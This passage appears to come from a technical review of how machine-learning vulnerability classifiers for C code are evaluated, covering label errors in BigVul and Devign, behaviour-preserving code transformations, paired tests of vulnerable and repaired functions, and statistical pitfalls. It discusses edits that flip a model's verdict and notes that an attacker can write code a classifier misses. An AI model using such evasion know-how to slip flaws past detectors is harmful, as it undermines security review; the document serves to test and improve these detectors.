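If the tool changes the first loop to `for (int i = 0; ...)` and deletes the line above it, `i` no longer exists in the second loop. Normally the compiler would reject the result. But if the file has a global variable called `i`, the code compiles and the second loop starts at the wrong place.

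The 23 out of 39 are transformations with at least one known failure, so the figure doesn't mean that 59% of edited functions are wrong. Some of the failures arose because Hort and colleagues used the tools on unfamiliar material. For example, one renaming tool didn't allow for the assembly code in some of Devign's C functions. Some of the 16 transformations that passed may also be faulty, because a transformation that breaks 5% of functions has a 36% chance of passing 20 checks.

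"Same behaviour" can also be too loose a standard for testing vulnerability classifiers. *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2020) notes that one of its seven transformations leaves normal runs unchanged but alters error handling. This may not matter to a network that predicts method names, but it can change the correct answer for a vulnerability classifier, since a program that handles a failed division may keep running where the original would have crashed.

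An edit that preserves the behaviour of the whole program can still change the class of a single function. *Towards Making Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detectors Robust* (2021) uses Tigress, a tool designed to preserve behaviour, and one of its edits splits a function with an integer overflow into two new functions. The program is as vulnerable as before, but a classifier that classifies one function at a time now receives two pieces, and one of them may be harmless.

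Language models can now write the variants as well. *Combining LLM and Dynamic Analysis for Universal Testing* (2026), a paper on testing static analysers, prompts a model for variants that keep both the program's behaviour and the number of warnings the analyser reports. A prompt can't guarantee either, so each variant still needs checking.

A correct transformation can expose a mistake even if nobody knows the right class. If two programs behave identically and the classifier gives them different classes, one of its answers must be wrong. Hort and colleagues used the 16 remaining transformations to test two language models trained to find vulnerabilities, and 49% of the predictions changed.

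That rate is suspiciously high. If the answers for the edited functions were unrelated to those for the originals, about half would differ. A majority vote over the edited versions also lowered the accuracy of one model, VulBERTa, from 64.7% to 51.4%, which is close to guessing. Perhaps the models are this fragile, but the experiment might also have given them the edited functions in a slightly different format. Running unedited functions through the same steps would show which it was.

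### Running the program

An input that makes `mix` divide by zero proves that the defect exists, and anyone can repeat the run. If the defect is a vulnerability, such an input is called a proof-of-concept input. Risse and colleagues point out that this input proves a vulnerability is present, but in practice nothing gives the same certainty that one is absent.

Compiling the program is the easiest first check. It removes probes that can't run, but a program that compiles may belong to either class. Ordinary tests only compare a program's output with the expected output, so they easily miss memory errors. A write just past the end of an array may damage memory that the program never reads again, which leaves the output correct. Sanitizers add checks to the compiled program that report an illegal memory access as soon as it happens.

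All these tools depend on the inputs. The expression `100 / (n - 123456)` fails for one of about 4.3 billion possible integers. A million different random tests would have about a 0.02% chance of including it. If they missed it, labeling the function "safe" would be a mistake, and a classifier that correctly flagged the function would seem to have raised a false alarm.

Tests of isolated functions can also report too many defects, because a test can call `mix` with `x` equal to 3 even if the real program never would. For a function from a real project, the test should therefore supply the triggering input where an attacker could, such as through a file or a network request. An evolved program has no surrounding project, so the researcher has to specify which arguments count as possible.

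### Proving the answer

A bounded model checker can cover all inputs at once. It unrolls each loop a fixed number of times and translates the program into a logical formula that has a solution only if some input causes a failure. A solver then either finds such an input or establishes that there is none within the bound. The bound matters in this function:

```c
int f(int n) {
    int d = 10;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) d--;
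    return 100 / d;
}
```

The function fails only if `n` is 10. The checker finds no failure when it unrolls the loop nine times, but it reports `n = 10` when it unrolls the loop ten times. So "no failure found" proves that the function can't fail only if the checker also shows that no run can exceed the unrolling bound.

This method suits generated programs because researchers can keep them small. `mix` has no loops, so a checker can cover all of its roughly $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ pairs of arguments. The method also works for larger collections, such as the FormAI dataset of C programs, which a language model wrote and a bounded model checker labelled.

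A proof covers only the property the researcher checked. A program that can never divide by zero may still write outside an array, so the label "no division by zero" is less likely to be wrong than "safe". The proof also depends on what the checker assumes about the inputs. If the checker allows every integer, it may report a failure that no real caller could cause.

### Labels from patches

Most real functions get their labels from security patches, and any probe made by editing such a function inherits its label, even if that label is wrong.

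Risse and colleagues measured how often these labels are wrong. They drew 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three widely used datasets. Two security researchers read the patch for each function and, where there was one, the public report of the vulnerability. The work took more than 150 hours. This is what they found:

| | BigVul | Devign | DiverseVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function was vulnerable | 39 | 47 | 65 |
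| Dataset had misidentified the patch | 13 | 27 | 1 |
| Change only followed from a repair elsewhere | 29 | 19 | 23 |
| Change was unrelated to the vulnerability | 19 | 4 | 11 |
| No decision | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The most common problem overall was that functions were labeled vulnerable when they had changed only because of a repair elsewhere. For example, a programmer may fix a buffer overflow by adding a parameter for the buffer's size. Every function that calls the repaired one then needs a small change too, and the dataset labels all of them vulnerable. Devign's main problem is different, because its builders selected patches by keywords in commit messages.

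An earlier check by Croft and colleagues, which Risse and colleagues cite, found fewer errors, with at least 20% of labels wrong in Devign and 45.7% in BigVul. The Devign figure from Croft and colleagues may be lower because it includes functions labelled safe, and those labels are more often correct. They also accepted the label "vulnerable" for a function that merely calls a vulnerable one, so part of the difference is about what the label should mean. Even the two researchers in the newer study initially disagreed on 18% of functions.

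With errors on this scale, a classifier that flagged every real vulnerability and nothing else would still appear to miss about half of the functions labeled "vulnerable" in Devign. A researcher who grouped those apparent misses by type could easily find a real pattern, such as many functions that pass a buffer to another function, but it would come from labeling errors in the dataset, not from a blind spot in the classifier.

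### When the answer depends on the caller

Correct labels don't solve the problem if the function's text leaves the question open. Risse and colleagues illustrate this with a function from TensorFlow Lite, a library for running neural networks on small devices. The function calculates the size of each piece when the library splits an array into equal parts. Reduced to its arithmetic, it works like this:

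```c
int slice_size(int input_size, int num_splits) {
    if (input_size % num_splits != 0) return -1;
    return input_size / num_splits;
}
```

Splitting an array of 12 elements into three gives pieces of four. Splitting it into five would leave a remainder, so the function returns an error. If `num_splits` is 0, the program crashes on the first line, which checks for uneven splits, because computing the remainder means dividing by zero.

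Whether this can happen depends on the rest of the program. Here are two possible callers:

```c
int careful(int n, int k) {
    return k > 0 ? slice_size(n, k) : -1;
}
int careless(int n, int k) {
    return slice_size(n, k);
}
```

If `careful` is the only caller, `num_splits` is never 0. If `careless` passes on a number from a file that an attacker can edit, the program is vulnerable. The text of `slice_size` is the same in both programs, so a classifier that receives nothing else must give the same answer for both, and one answer will be wrong.

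This sets a limit that no amount of training can overcome. If a share $p$ of the programs that contain a given function let a dangerous value through, the lowest possible error rate on that function is

$$\min(p,\ 1 - p)$$

With $p = 0.3$, the best strategy is always to output "safe", which is wrong 30% of the time. The most informative output would be a probability of 0.3. A probe that requires "vulnerable" or "safe" would penalise the classifier for an answer that reflects the evidence well.

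Almost all research on vulnerability classifiers nevertheless uses them to judge single functions. Risse and colleagues surveyed 81 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that 88% did this overall, and 95% in the final year. Only ten papers used a file, a code change, a program or a whole repository.

The researchers then examined the 151 functions in their sample that really were vulnerable. Judging any of them vulnerable required information from outside the function. In 43% to 52% of cases, depending on the dataset, that information concerned another function that the code calls, and in 40% to 47% it concerned the arguments. The remaining cases involved global variables, type declarations or the system the program runs on.

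They also tried to invent a context in which each of 90 functions labelled safe would be vulnerable, and succeeded for 82. Together, these results support their claim that for more than 90% of the functions, you can't decide whether the function is vulnerable without context.

The two halves of this evidence are not equally strong. Inventing a dangerous context for a C function is often easy, since a function that uses a pointer without checking it will usually crash if a caller passes a null pointer, as in one of the published examples. The 82 successes show that the text of these functions doesn't prove them safe, but they don't show that a dangerous caller is likely. The result for the vulnerable functions also reflects the researchers' counting rule. If the repair could have gone in either the function or its caller, they counted the function as the vulnerable one, and such a case depends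 on the caller by definition.

Even when the text can't settle a question, it may support a good guess. An unchecked division by a parameter is more likely to cause trouble than a checked one, and names or comments may hint at where a value comes from. Risse and colleagues conclude that there is currently no evidence that these classifiers can identify vulnerabilities in single functions. Their data show that the usual benchmarks can't provide such evidence, but a classifier could still give useful warnings about risky functions.

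Generated probes can avoid much of the difficulty because their author controls the context. The author can include the caller in the probe, or define a function as vulnerable if any argument of the declared type makes it fail. Under that definition, `slice_size` is vulnerable whatever its callers do. But a classifier trained on patches learned a different definition, so it may disagree with the expected answer for that reason alone.

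### High scores without enough information

If the text often can't settle the question, it is odd that classifiers achieve high scores. To see how little information was needed, Risse and colleagues trained a simple model that received only the number of times each word occurs in a function. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. The first two columns of this table give their F1 scores, and the last two are calculated from their other figures:

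| Dataset | Leading detector | Word counts | Always "vulnerable" | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| Devign | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| DiverseVul | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.79 |

The "Always 'vulnerable'" column shows the scores of a program that flags every function. Its recall is 100%, and its precision equals the share of functions labelled vulnerable, which is 4.5%, 47.9% and 5.4% respectively. The last column shows the scores of an imaginary detector that flags exactly the real vulnerabilities. Its scores are based on the assumptions that the 100 relabelled functions are typical and that all functions labelled safe are safe.

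Most of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels are wrong, so a perfect detector of real vulnerabilities would disagree with most of them. A word-count classifier scores almost as high on BigVul as the leading detector, and both score far higher than the perfect detector would. A score of 0.96 must therefore come largely from predicting which functions a patch touched. Sampling error can't explain these high scores, because the perfect detector would score only 0.67 even if half of the "vulnerable" labels were correct.

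The Devign result is weaker evidence than it seems, since flagging everything as vulnerable beats word counts on F1. Accuracy is a better measure for Devign because its classes are nearly balanced. Word counts reach 63% accuracy, compared with 68% for the leading detector and about 52% for a program that always answers "safe", so word counts contain some information about Devign's labels. On DiverseVul they contain almost none, so the leading detector must be using something else, which could be real signs of a vulnerability or a subtler shortcut.

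Risse and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved that neural classifiers depend on such shortcuts. For anyone working with probes, the BigVul row is a reason to be wary of agreement as well as disagreement. If the dataset and the classifier both call a harmless function vulnerable, there is no disagreement to prompt an investigation.

### Programs that nobody would write

A probe can have a proven class and still be a poor test because it is invalid or unnatural. An invalid probe lies outside the classifier's task, for example because it doesn't compile or is written in another language. An unnatural probe is a valid program that programmers are unlikely to write, such as `mix`.

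Test image generators such as DeepJanus have a similar problem. A distorted handwritten 5 may still be a valid digit but look more like a 6, which makes its label wrong, or it may be an unreadable scribble, for which no label is right. Most people can judge a digit at a glance, but judging whether a strange program contains a buffer overflow takes expertise and time.

One common measure of naturalness is cross-entropy, the average surprise of a language model as it reads the code. For a program with $N$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$, it is

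$$H = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. Lower values mean more predictable code. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* reports that its 11 transformations did not make code less natural by this measure.

An average can hide a very odd line. Suppose the tokens in a 200-token function have an average surprise of 2 bits, and an edit replaces ten of them with tokens of 8 bits each. The average rises only to 2.3. Measuring the changed lines separately would be more informative. Cross-entropy also can't determine the correct class, since buffer overflows are often ordinary code.

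Some unnatural probes are worth keeping. Attackers can write strange code to hide a flaw, and code generators and obfuscators also produce programs unlike those people write. Odd programs can also help isolate the cause of a classifier's answer. If two equally odd programs differ only in a cast and the classifier's answer changes, the oddness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

But unnatural probes can't show how often the classifier fails in normal use. If it wrongly flags 60% of evolved programs, the figure for ordinary functions might be 5% or 50%. It's better to keep the unnatural probes, record how natural each one is, and report their error rates separately.

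### Working through one disagreement

The order of the checks matters, because there is little point in explaining a classifier's mistake before establishing that it made one. For `mix`, one could proceed as follows:

1. **Check the input.** The method compiles. It is also far shorter than CuBERT's limit of 512 tokens, so the classifier received all of it. If either check failed, the probe would be invalid.

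2. **State the question precisely.** Here it is whether any pair of integers can make the method divide by zero. If the classifier's developers used another definition of "vulnerable", the researcher should note this now.

3. **Find out where the expected class came from.** The label "safe" rests only on the assumption that the grammar produces no flaws, so the class is still unknown. For a function from a dataset, this step would mean reading the patch. For an edited function, it would mean compiling both versions and comparing their behaviour.

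4. **Look for an input that triggers the flaw, and then for a proof that none exists.** Random testing could easily miss the flaw in `mix`, but a bounded model checker would find a failing pair such as `x = 3` and `y = 0`. The expected class was wrong, and the classifier's answer was correct.

5. **Ask whether the context could change the result.** If every caller guaranteed that `x` is greater than 3, `a` could never be 0 and the method would be safe. `mix` has no callers, so the definition from step 2 applies and the defect counts as real. For a function from a project, the researcher would have to inspect the callers, and might have to record the case as undecidable.

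6. **Repair the defect and run the classifier again.** Adding `if (a == 0) { return 0; }` before the last line makes the method safe for all arguments, which the checker can confirm. Suppose the classifier still outputs "vulnerable", with a probability of 0.93. This is a genuine false alarm, and it suggests that the earlier correct answer may have had little to do with the missing check.

7. **Repeat the test in natural code.** The researcher collects ordinary functions that check a divisor before using it, such as ones that calculate an average, and confirms that they are safe. If the classifier flags these far more often than other safe functions, it has a blind spot for guarded divisions. If it flags only the evolved methods, the false alarm belongs with the results for unnatural code.

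## How should generated probes be used in an evaluation?

Once researchers know the correct class of each probe, they can hold a classifier to two demands. If an edit leaves a program's class unchanged, the verdict should stay the same, and if an edit adds or removes the defect, the verdict should change too. Risse and Böhme formulate both demands in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*. They write $g(c)$ for the correct class of a program $c$, with 1 for "vulnerable" and 0 for "safe". An edit $t$ preserves the class if $g(t(c)) = g(c)$ and inverts it if $g(t(c)) \neq g(c)$. Either way, a sound classifier $f$ should be right both before and after the edit:

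$$f(c) = g(c) \quad \text{and} \quad f(t(c)) = g(t(c))$$

A classifier can keep its verdict under harmless edits, or change it after repairs, without detecting vulnerabilities. One that outputs "vulnerable" for every input is perfectly stable under renaming, reordering and every other harmless edit, but it also outputs "vulnerable" after every repair. One that stores the exact text of each vulnerable function in the test and outputs "safe" for everything else changes its verdict after every repair, but also when somebody renames a variable or adds a space.

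An evaluation therefore needs both kinds of edit, preferably on the same functions. A classifier passes only if it labels a vulnerable function and its renamed copy "vulnerable" and the repaired copy "safe". The program that flags everything fails on the repaired copy, and the one with the stored texts fails on the renamed copy.

### Vulnerable functions and their repairs

Harmless edits are easy to generate, but removing a real defect requires knowing what it is. Security patches show what the defect was, and Risse and Böhme used them to build a dataset called VulnPatchPairs. They started from the vulnerable functions in Devign, which come from the video library FFmpeg and the machine emulator QEMU. Devign records which code change repaired each function but leaves out the repaired version, so they fetched it from the projects' histories. VulnPatchPairs contains 26,200 functions, half labelled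 vulnerable and half their repaired versions.

Their second algorithm trains two copies of a classifier. One copy learns from Devign's usual mixture of vulnerable functions and unrelated safe ones, and the other learns from pairs. Each copy then takes both kinds of test. Risse and Böhme ran the algorithm on six pre-trained transformers, five of them from a public leaderboard for this dataset. These are the accuracies in per cent, with the training data before the arrow and the test data after it:

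| Classifier | Usual → usual | Usual → pairs | Pairs → pairs | Pairs → usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 69.3 | 41.4 | 61.6 | 54.6 |
| CoTexT | 67.3 | 50.3 | 60.7 | 57.5 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 65.5 | 34.2 | 59.6 | 54.6 |
| CodeBERT | 65.1 | 29.4 | 57.1 | 54.8 |
| VulBERTa | 63.9 | 52.7 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| PLBart | 63.3 | 52.4 | 59.8 | 57.2 |
| Average | 65.7 | 43.4 | 59.8 | 55.9 |

Classifiers with the usual training averaged 43.4% on pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. Training on pairs raised this to 59.8%, but the classifiers trained that way averaged only 55.9% on the usual test. About 54% of the functions in that dataset are safe, so always answering "safe" would have scored nearly as high.

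A score below 50% is odd, because a classifier that gives both functions of a pair the same verdict is right about exactly one of them and scores 50%. To score lower, a classifier has to call the vulnerable function safe and the repaired one vulnerable more often than it gets both right. Wrong labels can't cause this by themselves. If a function was never vulnerable, a perfect classifier would call both versions safe and still score 50% on that pair. Even if only 36% of the "vulnerable" labels are correct, as *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* found in a sample of 50, a perfect classifier would score 68%.

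Repairs usually add code, so a classifier that associates longer functions with vulnerabilities could label the repaired function vulnerable and the original safe. Risse and Böhme didn't test this explanation. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because their published recall and false-positive rates don't match all of the published accuracies. For CodeBERT, the rates imply an accuracy of 37%, but the published figure is 29.4%.

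### Four outcomes for a pair

Accuracy over single functions doesn't reveal how a classifier fails on pairs. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* therefore treats each pair as one item with four possible outcomes:

| | Repair flagged | Repair cleared |
|---|---|---|
| **Vulnerable function flagged** | Both flagged | Correct |
| **Vulnerable function cleared** | Reversed | Both cleared |

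Pair-level accuracy is the share of correct pairs. Let $C$, $V$, $B$ and $R$ be the shares of pairs that are correct, both flagged, both cleared and reversed. Recall on the pairs is then $C + V$ and the false-positive rate is $V + R$, which gives

$$C - R = \text{recall} - \text{false-positive rate} \qquad \text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(C - R)$$

An average accuracy of 43.4% therefore means that reversed pairs outnumber correct ones by about 13 percentage points.

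Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, call $C - R$ the net score. They compare classifiers with a null model that flags every function with the same probability $p$, whatever it contains. Its shares are

$$C = R = p(1-p) \qquad V = p^2 \qquad B = (1-p)^2$$

At $p = 0.5$ the null model is a coin flip, and its pair-level accuracy is 25%. Only three of the 68 language models in the study did better. But the null model's net score is 0 for every $p$, so net score is a fairer measure of whether the verdict depends on the difference between the two functions.

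Four of these models show how much the choice of measure matters. All figures are percentages from the same 1,000 pairs, except the net score, which is in percentage points:

| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4 | 53.0 | 17.9 | 3.7 | 21.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7 | 44.3 | 23.7 | 11.2 | 9.5 | 59.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7 | 53.3 | 27.1 | 1.9 | 15.8 | 62.8 |
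| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 | 81.9 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 9.2 | 67.2 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 but the lowest pair-level accuracy, because it flagged both functions in 82% of the pairs. The much smaller Qwen3-8B has higher pair-level accuracy than Claude Opus 4.8, but it reversed six times as many pairs and has a lower net score. Cichoń and Dmitruk compared seven models on six sets of pairs. Across the 42 combinations of model and set, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both functions, but only 0.16 with pair-level accuracy.

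Two classifiers can have similarly poor pair-level accuracy for opposite reasons. After training on PrimeVul, the language model StarCoder2 got 2.3% of pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions right and labeled both functions safe in 88.3%. *VulTriage* (2026) reports that its versions of CodeBERT and LineVul got no pairs right because they almost always answered "vulnerable". StarCoder2's developers would need to reduce missed flaws, while developers of the other two would need to reduce false alarms on repaired code.

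A classifier might do well on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions because it associates added code with safety, even if the addition is unrelated to the flaw. In the data that Cichoń and Dmitruk used, the repaired function is longer in 87.5% of pairs, since most repairs add a check or other code. One way to test for this association is to add a harmless check of the same length to the vulnerable function. It also helps to report results separately for repairs that only delete code.

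### A good F1 without telling the classes apart

The choice of safe functions can change a result completely. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect with a test framework called TrapEval. It has two datasets with the same 24,747 vulnerable C and C++ functions. In one, the 19,418 safe functions are repairs of the vulnerable ones, and in the other they are unrelated functions. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five language models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters on each dataset, once with only the verdicts as training targets and once with reasoning that a larger model had written from the correct answer and the patch's description.

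These are the results for Qwen3-8B without reasoning, in per cent:

| Safe functions in training | Safe functions in test | Recall | False-positive rate | Difference | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Unrelated | 84.37 | 22.78 | 61.6 | 83.65 |
| Unrelated | Repairs | 97.46 | 94.38 | 3.1 | 72.69 |
| Repairs | Repairs | 72.41 | 62.48 | 9.9 | 66.06 |
| Repairs | Unrelated | 77.06 | 74.86 | 2.2 | 65.85 |

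An F1 of 72.69% in the second row looks respectable until one compares it with a program that always answers "vulnerable". The F1 of that program depends on the share $\pi$ of vulnerable functions in the test set, which one can work out from the accuracy in this row, 58.13%:

$$0.5813 = 0.9746\,\pi + (1 - 0.9438)(1 - \pi)$$

The solution is $\pi \approx 0.572$. A program that flags everything has a recall of 100% and a precision of 57.2%, so its F1 is

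$$\frac{2 \times 0.572 \times 1}{0.572 + 1} \approx 72.8\%$$

The fine-tuned model is therefore no better than a constant answer by this measure. The same constant answer scores slightly lower on a balanced set. *AEGIS* (2026) calculates that flagging all 870 functions in PrimeVul's paired test set gives an F1 of 67%, with a false-positive rate of 100%.

This undermines one of Huang and colleagues' comparisons. They write that models trained with unrelated functions do noticeably better than models trained with repairs when tested on the other dataset. For Qwen3-8B, the F1 scores behind this claim are 72.69% and 65.85%, but recall and false-positive rate differ by only 3.1 and 2.2 points, so neither model separates the classes usefully.

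For all five models, training with unrelated functions gives a higher F1 on pairs than training with repairs, but a smaller difference between recall and false-positive rate. That difference is 1.7 to 3.4 points with unrelated functions and 5.2 to 11.4 points with repairs. So training on pairs seems to help a little on pairs.

Their main finding still holds, since the difference falls from 61.6 to 3.1 points when repairs replace the unrelated functions in the test. But part of this fall may have another cause. Both datasets contain the same vulnerable functions, so a model's recall should be nearly the same on either test. Yet it rises from 84% to 97% on the pair test, and the other four models show a similar rise. This could happen if Huang and colleagues split the two datasets separately, because most of the vulnerable functions in the pair test would then also be in the training data of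 the model that learned from unrelated functions. That model might flag the repairs because they are nearly identical to functions it had memorised as vulnerable. The published description doesn't rule out separate splits.

### Stability and similarity in TrapEval

TrapEval also tests the first demand, using seven transformations that rename the parameters or the function, or add unreachable code, comments, spaces, line breaks or an unused function. These lowered F1 by 3.9 to 7.2 points for the models trained only on verdicts. For the models trained with reasoning, F1 mostly fell by no more than 1.1 points.

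Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the models more robust. However, on unedited pairs, the models trained with reasoning on pairs had recall only 3.1 to 6.6 points above their false-positive rate. Stable verdicts are of little use if they barely depend on whether the flaw is present. F1 can also stay level while many individual verdicts change, if about equal numbers become right and wrong.

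Reasoning reduced false alarms on repaired code. For Llama-3.1-8B trained with unrelated functions, the false-positive rate fell from 94.4% to 64.6%. But recall also fell, from 97.0% to 69.4%, so the gap between the two rates grew by only about two points. Most of the improvement came from the model flagging fewer functions, whether repaired or not.

Huang and colleagues suspected that models rely on the amount of changed text rather than on the flaw. In a further experiment, they measured the similarity of the two functions in each pair with CodeBLEU, which compares the words, structure and data flow of two pieces of code. For the models without reasoning, the five rank correlations between similarity and correct predictions were between −0.033 and −0.074. All were statistically significant, but even the strongest accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ranks.

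Averages over groups of pairs make the effect look larger. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 53.8% on the most similar pairs to 64.1% on the least similar. Neither figure shows that the models use the amount of change as a cue. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a pair that differs in only a few tokens is harder for any classifier, and for a human expert too.

### Failure rates and errors in use

Suppose a search finds a misclassified variant for 90% of the functions it starts from. This doesn't mean that the classifier would be wrong about 90% of the functions in a real project, or even about 90% of edited functions. As with renaming, a long search can succeed even if few edits work. If a share $r$ of them causes a wrong verdict, the chance of finding at least one in $n$ independent random tries is

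$$1 - (1 - r)^n$$

| Share of edits that cause a wrong verdict | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Trying 1,000 edits on a classifier that fails on one in a thousand is about as likely to find a failure as trying 100 edits on a classifier that fails on one in a hundred.

The error rate in use depends on something that the search doesn't measure at all, which is how often each kind of program occurs. If the functions in a project fall into separate kinds, or slices, and slice $s$ makes up a share $w_s$ of them with an error rate of $e_s$, the overall error rate is

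$$E = \sum_s w_s\, e_s$$

Here is an invented example for 10,000 functions:

| Slice | Share of functions | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder with a divisor from outside | 0.4% | 90% | 36 |
| Other functions with a loop | 30% | 6% | 180 |
| Everything else | 69.6% | 2% | 139 |

The overall error rate is about 3.6%. The remainder functions are a severe blind spot, but eliminating every error on them would lower the overall rate only to about 3.2%. Halving the error rate on functions with loops would prevent more than twice as many errors as eliminating those on remainder functions.

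A researcher has to estimate both factors separately from the search. They can estimate the share by counting how many functions in a sample of real projects match the description of the slice. To estimate the error rate, they need a random sample of ordinary functions from the slice. If real examples are too rare, they can use generated ones, but must then assume that these are about as hard as real ones.

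How often a kind of function appears in ordinary code matters less if an attacker chooses the program, because an attacker who wants to get a flaw past a classifier can write exactly the kind it misses. The right measure is then the chance of success within a given number of tries, provided that the search has the same access to the classifier as the attacker would. A search that reads the classifier's probability after every edit overestimates the success of an attacker who gets only one verdict.

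### Search effort and the random baseline

Anyone who publishes a failure rate should say how many times the search ran the classifier for each starting function, how many edits it could combine and when it stopped. Trying random edits with the same budget provides a baseline. If a guided search succeeds on 90% of functions and random edits succeed on 85%, the classifier is fragile under almost any change. If random edits succeed on only 5%, the failures are rare and the search is good at finding them.

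The failures should only include functions that the classifier got right before the edit.

### Checking the probes

Evaluators should report how they checked the probes' labels, how many they checked and how many were wrong. They should also report how many probes they discarded. If a compiler rejects most programs with pointers, for example, the remaining probes are no longer typical of what the generator was meant to test.

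A probe can also reveal its own label. Norton, Eyers and Liesaputra (2026) point out that Juliet puts labels into function names, some of which contain the word "bad". *VulnBench*, their framework for comparing vulnerability classifiers, can replace such names before a classifier receives the code. A generator that always puts the flaw in the last statement would create the same problem, and renaming would not fix it.

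### Results for each transformation

Averaging over transformations hides large differences between them. In experiments by Risse and Böhme, harmless edits to Devign's test functions lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on average. Extra white space made almost no difference, and renaming lowered accuracy by about one point or less. Adding a call to an empty function lowered it by 1.8 to 18.1 points, depending on the classifier. These figures are also net changes. A fall of two points could mean that 2% of verdicts became wrong, or that 12% became wrong and 10% became right, so it's better to report both kinds of change.

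*Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock et al., 2026) is a good model for this kind of report, although it covers agents rather than classifiers. The agents are language models that can run commands, and their task is to recover a secret text from a program with a deliberate weakness. The researchers expanded each of 16 Python challenges into a family of 24 versions, including the original, that the same strategy can solve, and they confirmed this by running a reference solution on the versions. Each new version differs from its parent by one step, so comparing the two isolates that step's effect.

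The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, across 13 model configurations with five runs each:

| Version | Solved | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% | 96.7–99.3% |
| Renamed identifiers | 97.3% | 95.8–98.9% |
| Added comments | 97.0% | 95.1–98.9% |
| Added conditionals | 95.1% | 93.0–97.2% |
| Added functions | 94.3% | 91.9–96.8% |
| Added loops | 88.5% | 85.4–91.5% |
| All four additions | 64.0% | 58.9–69.2% |
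| Compressed and encrypted by an obfuscator | 28.4% | 22.8–33.9% |

The four additions lower the success rate by 34 points when applied together, twice the sum of their separate effects (17 points). Honarvar and colleagues limited the number of insertions to keep the combined version's size comparable, so it isn't simply four times as long. An evaluation that applied only one transformation at a time would have missed the larger drop.

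Each attempt had a limit of 200,000 tokens, and 97.9% of failures occurred because the agent reached that limit. The low success rates therefore show that the altered programs took more work, but the agents might have solved them with a larger token budget. Three of the original challenges were useless for comparing models because nearly all models solved every version of them.

The evaluation should also include at least one type of edit that was not used in training. A classifier trained on renamed programs may do well on a renaming test and still be sensitive to added statements. Risse and Böhme's first algorithm checks for this by training the classifier with one transformation and testing it with another.

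### The threshold

A classifier that outputs a probability also needs a threshold, and the usual value of 0.5 is often a poor choice. VulnBench tries values from 0.1 to 0.9 on validation data, which it uses for neither training nor the final test, and keeps the one with the highest F1. *It turns out that ML-based Vulnerability Detection is not solved at all* (Norton, 2026) reports that this raised F1 in 96.7% of experiments across seven models and twelve datasets. For models with the standard training method, the average gain was 0.148 on a scale from 0 to 1.

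This makes comparisons fairer, because a new model can otherwise appear better just because its default threshold suits the data. But moving the threshold doesn't change how the model ranks functions by probability. The gain in F1 may come largely from flagging more functions, so the two demands still need their own test. Evaluators should set the threshold before probing begins, because a search for programs near the decision boundary finds different ones at 0.3 than at 0.5.

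As a stricter alternative, *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* proposes setting the threshold so that the classifier flags at most 0.5% of safe functions, and reporting the share of vulnerabilities it misses. A version of CodeBERT with an F1 of 63% on the BigVul dataset missed 82% of vulnerabilities under this limit.

### Uncertainty

Small differences between classifiers' scores are often noise. One way to estimate this noise is the bootstrap, which repeatedly samples the test pairs at random, with replacement, and recalculates the score each time. The middle 95% of these scores gives a confidence interval. For pair-level accuracy, Cichoń and Dmitruk found intervals of about ±5 percentage points with 200 pairs and ±2.5 with 1,000. They recommend ranking one model above another only if both are scored on the same pairs and the interval for the difference in their scores excludes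 zero.

Such intervals are too narrow if the pairs are related. *SBVUL* (2026) retrieved the surrounding code for 414 pairs in PrimeVul's paired test set and found that 43% came from just three projects: TensorFlow, the Linux kernel and the editor Vim. If a classifier handles one project's conventions badly, it may fail on dozens of pairs. *SBVUL* therefore took at most ten pairs from any project. Another solution is to resample whole projects in the bootstrap instead of single pairs.

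Generated probes are often variants of the same program, so the natural unit of analysis is the starting function or the evolutionary run. Treating every variant as independent can make a confidence interval too narrow. Honarvar and colleagues published a 90% interval of ±5.5 points for the obfuscated versions, but it would be about ±2.3 points if their 1,040 attempts were independent.

Language models can also give different answers to the same input. *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* ran 50 models ten times on each of 50 known vulnerabilities, selected because models detect them only some of the time. The results varied more between runs than a fixed chance of detection would predict. When a language model's answers vary between runs, a verdict that changes after an edit might have changed anyway. An evaluation should therefore run the model several times on the unedited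 function too, and attribute the change to the edit only if verdicts change more often with it than without it.

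## Does retraining on generated programs remove a blind spot?

Researchers can try to remove a blind spot by training the classifier on the kind of program it gets wrong. They collect misclassified probes, verify the labels, add the probes to the training data, retrain the classifier and repeat the test. This is a form of data augmentation, which means adding generated or transformed examples to a dataset.

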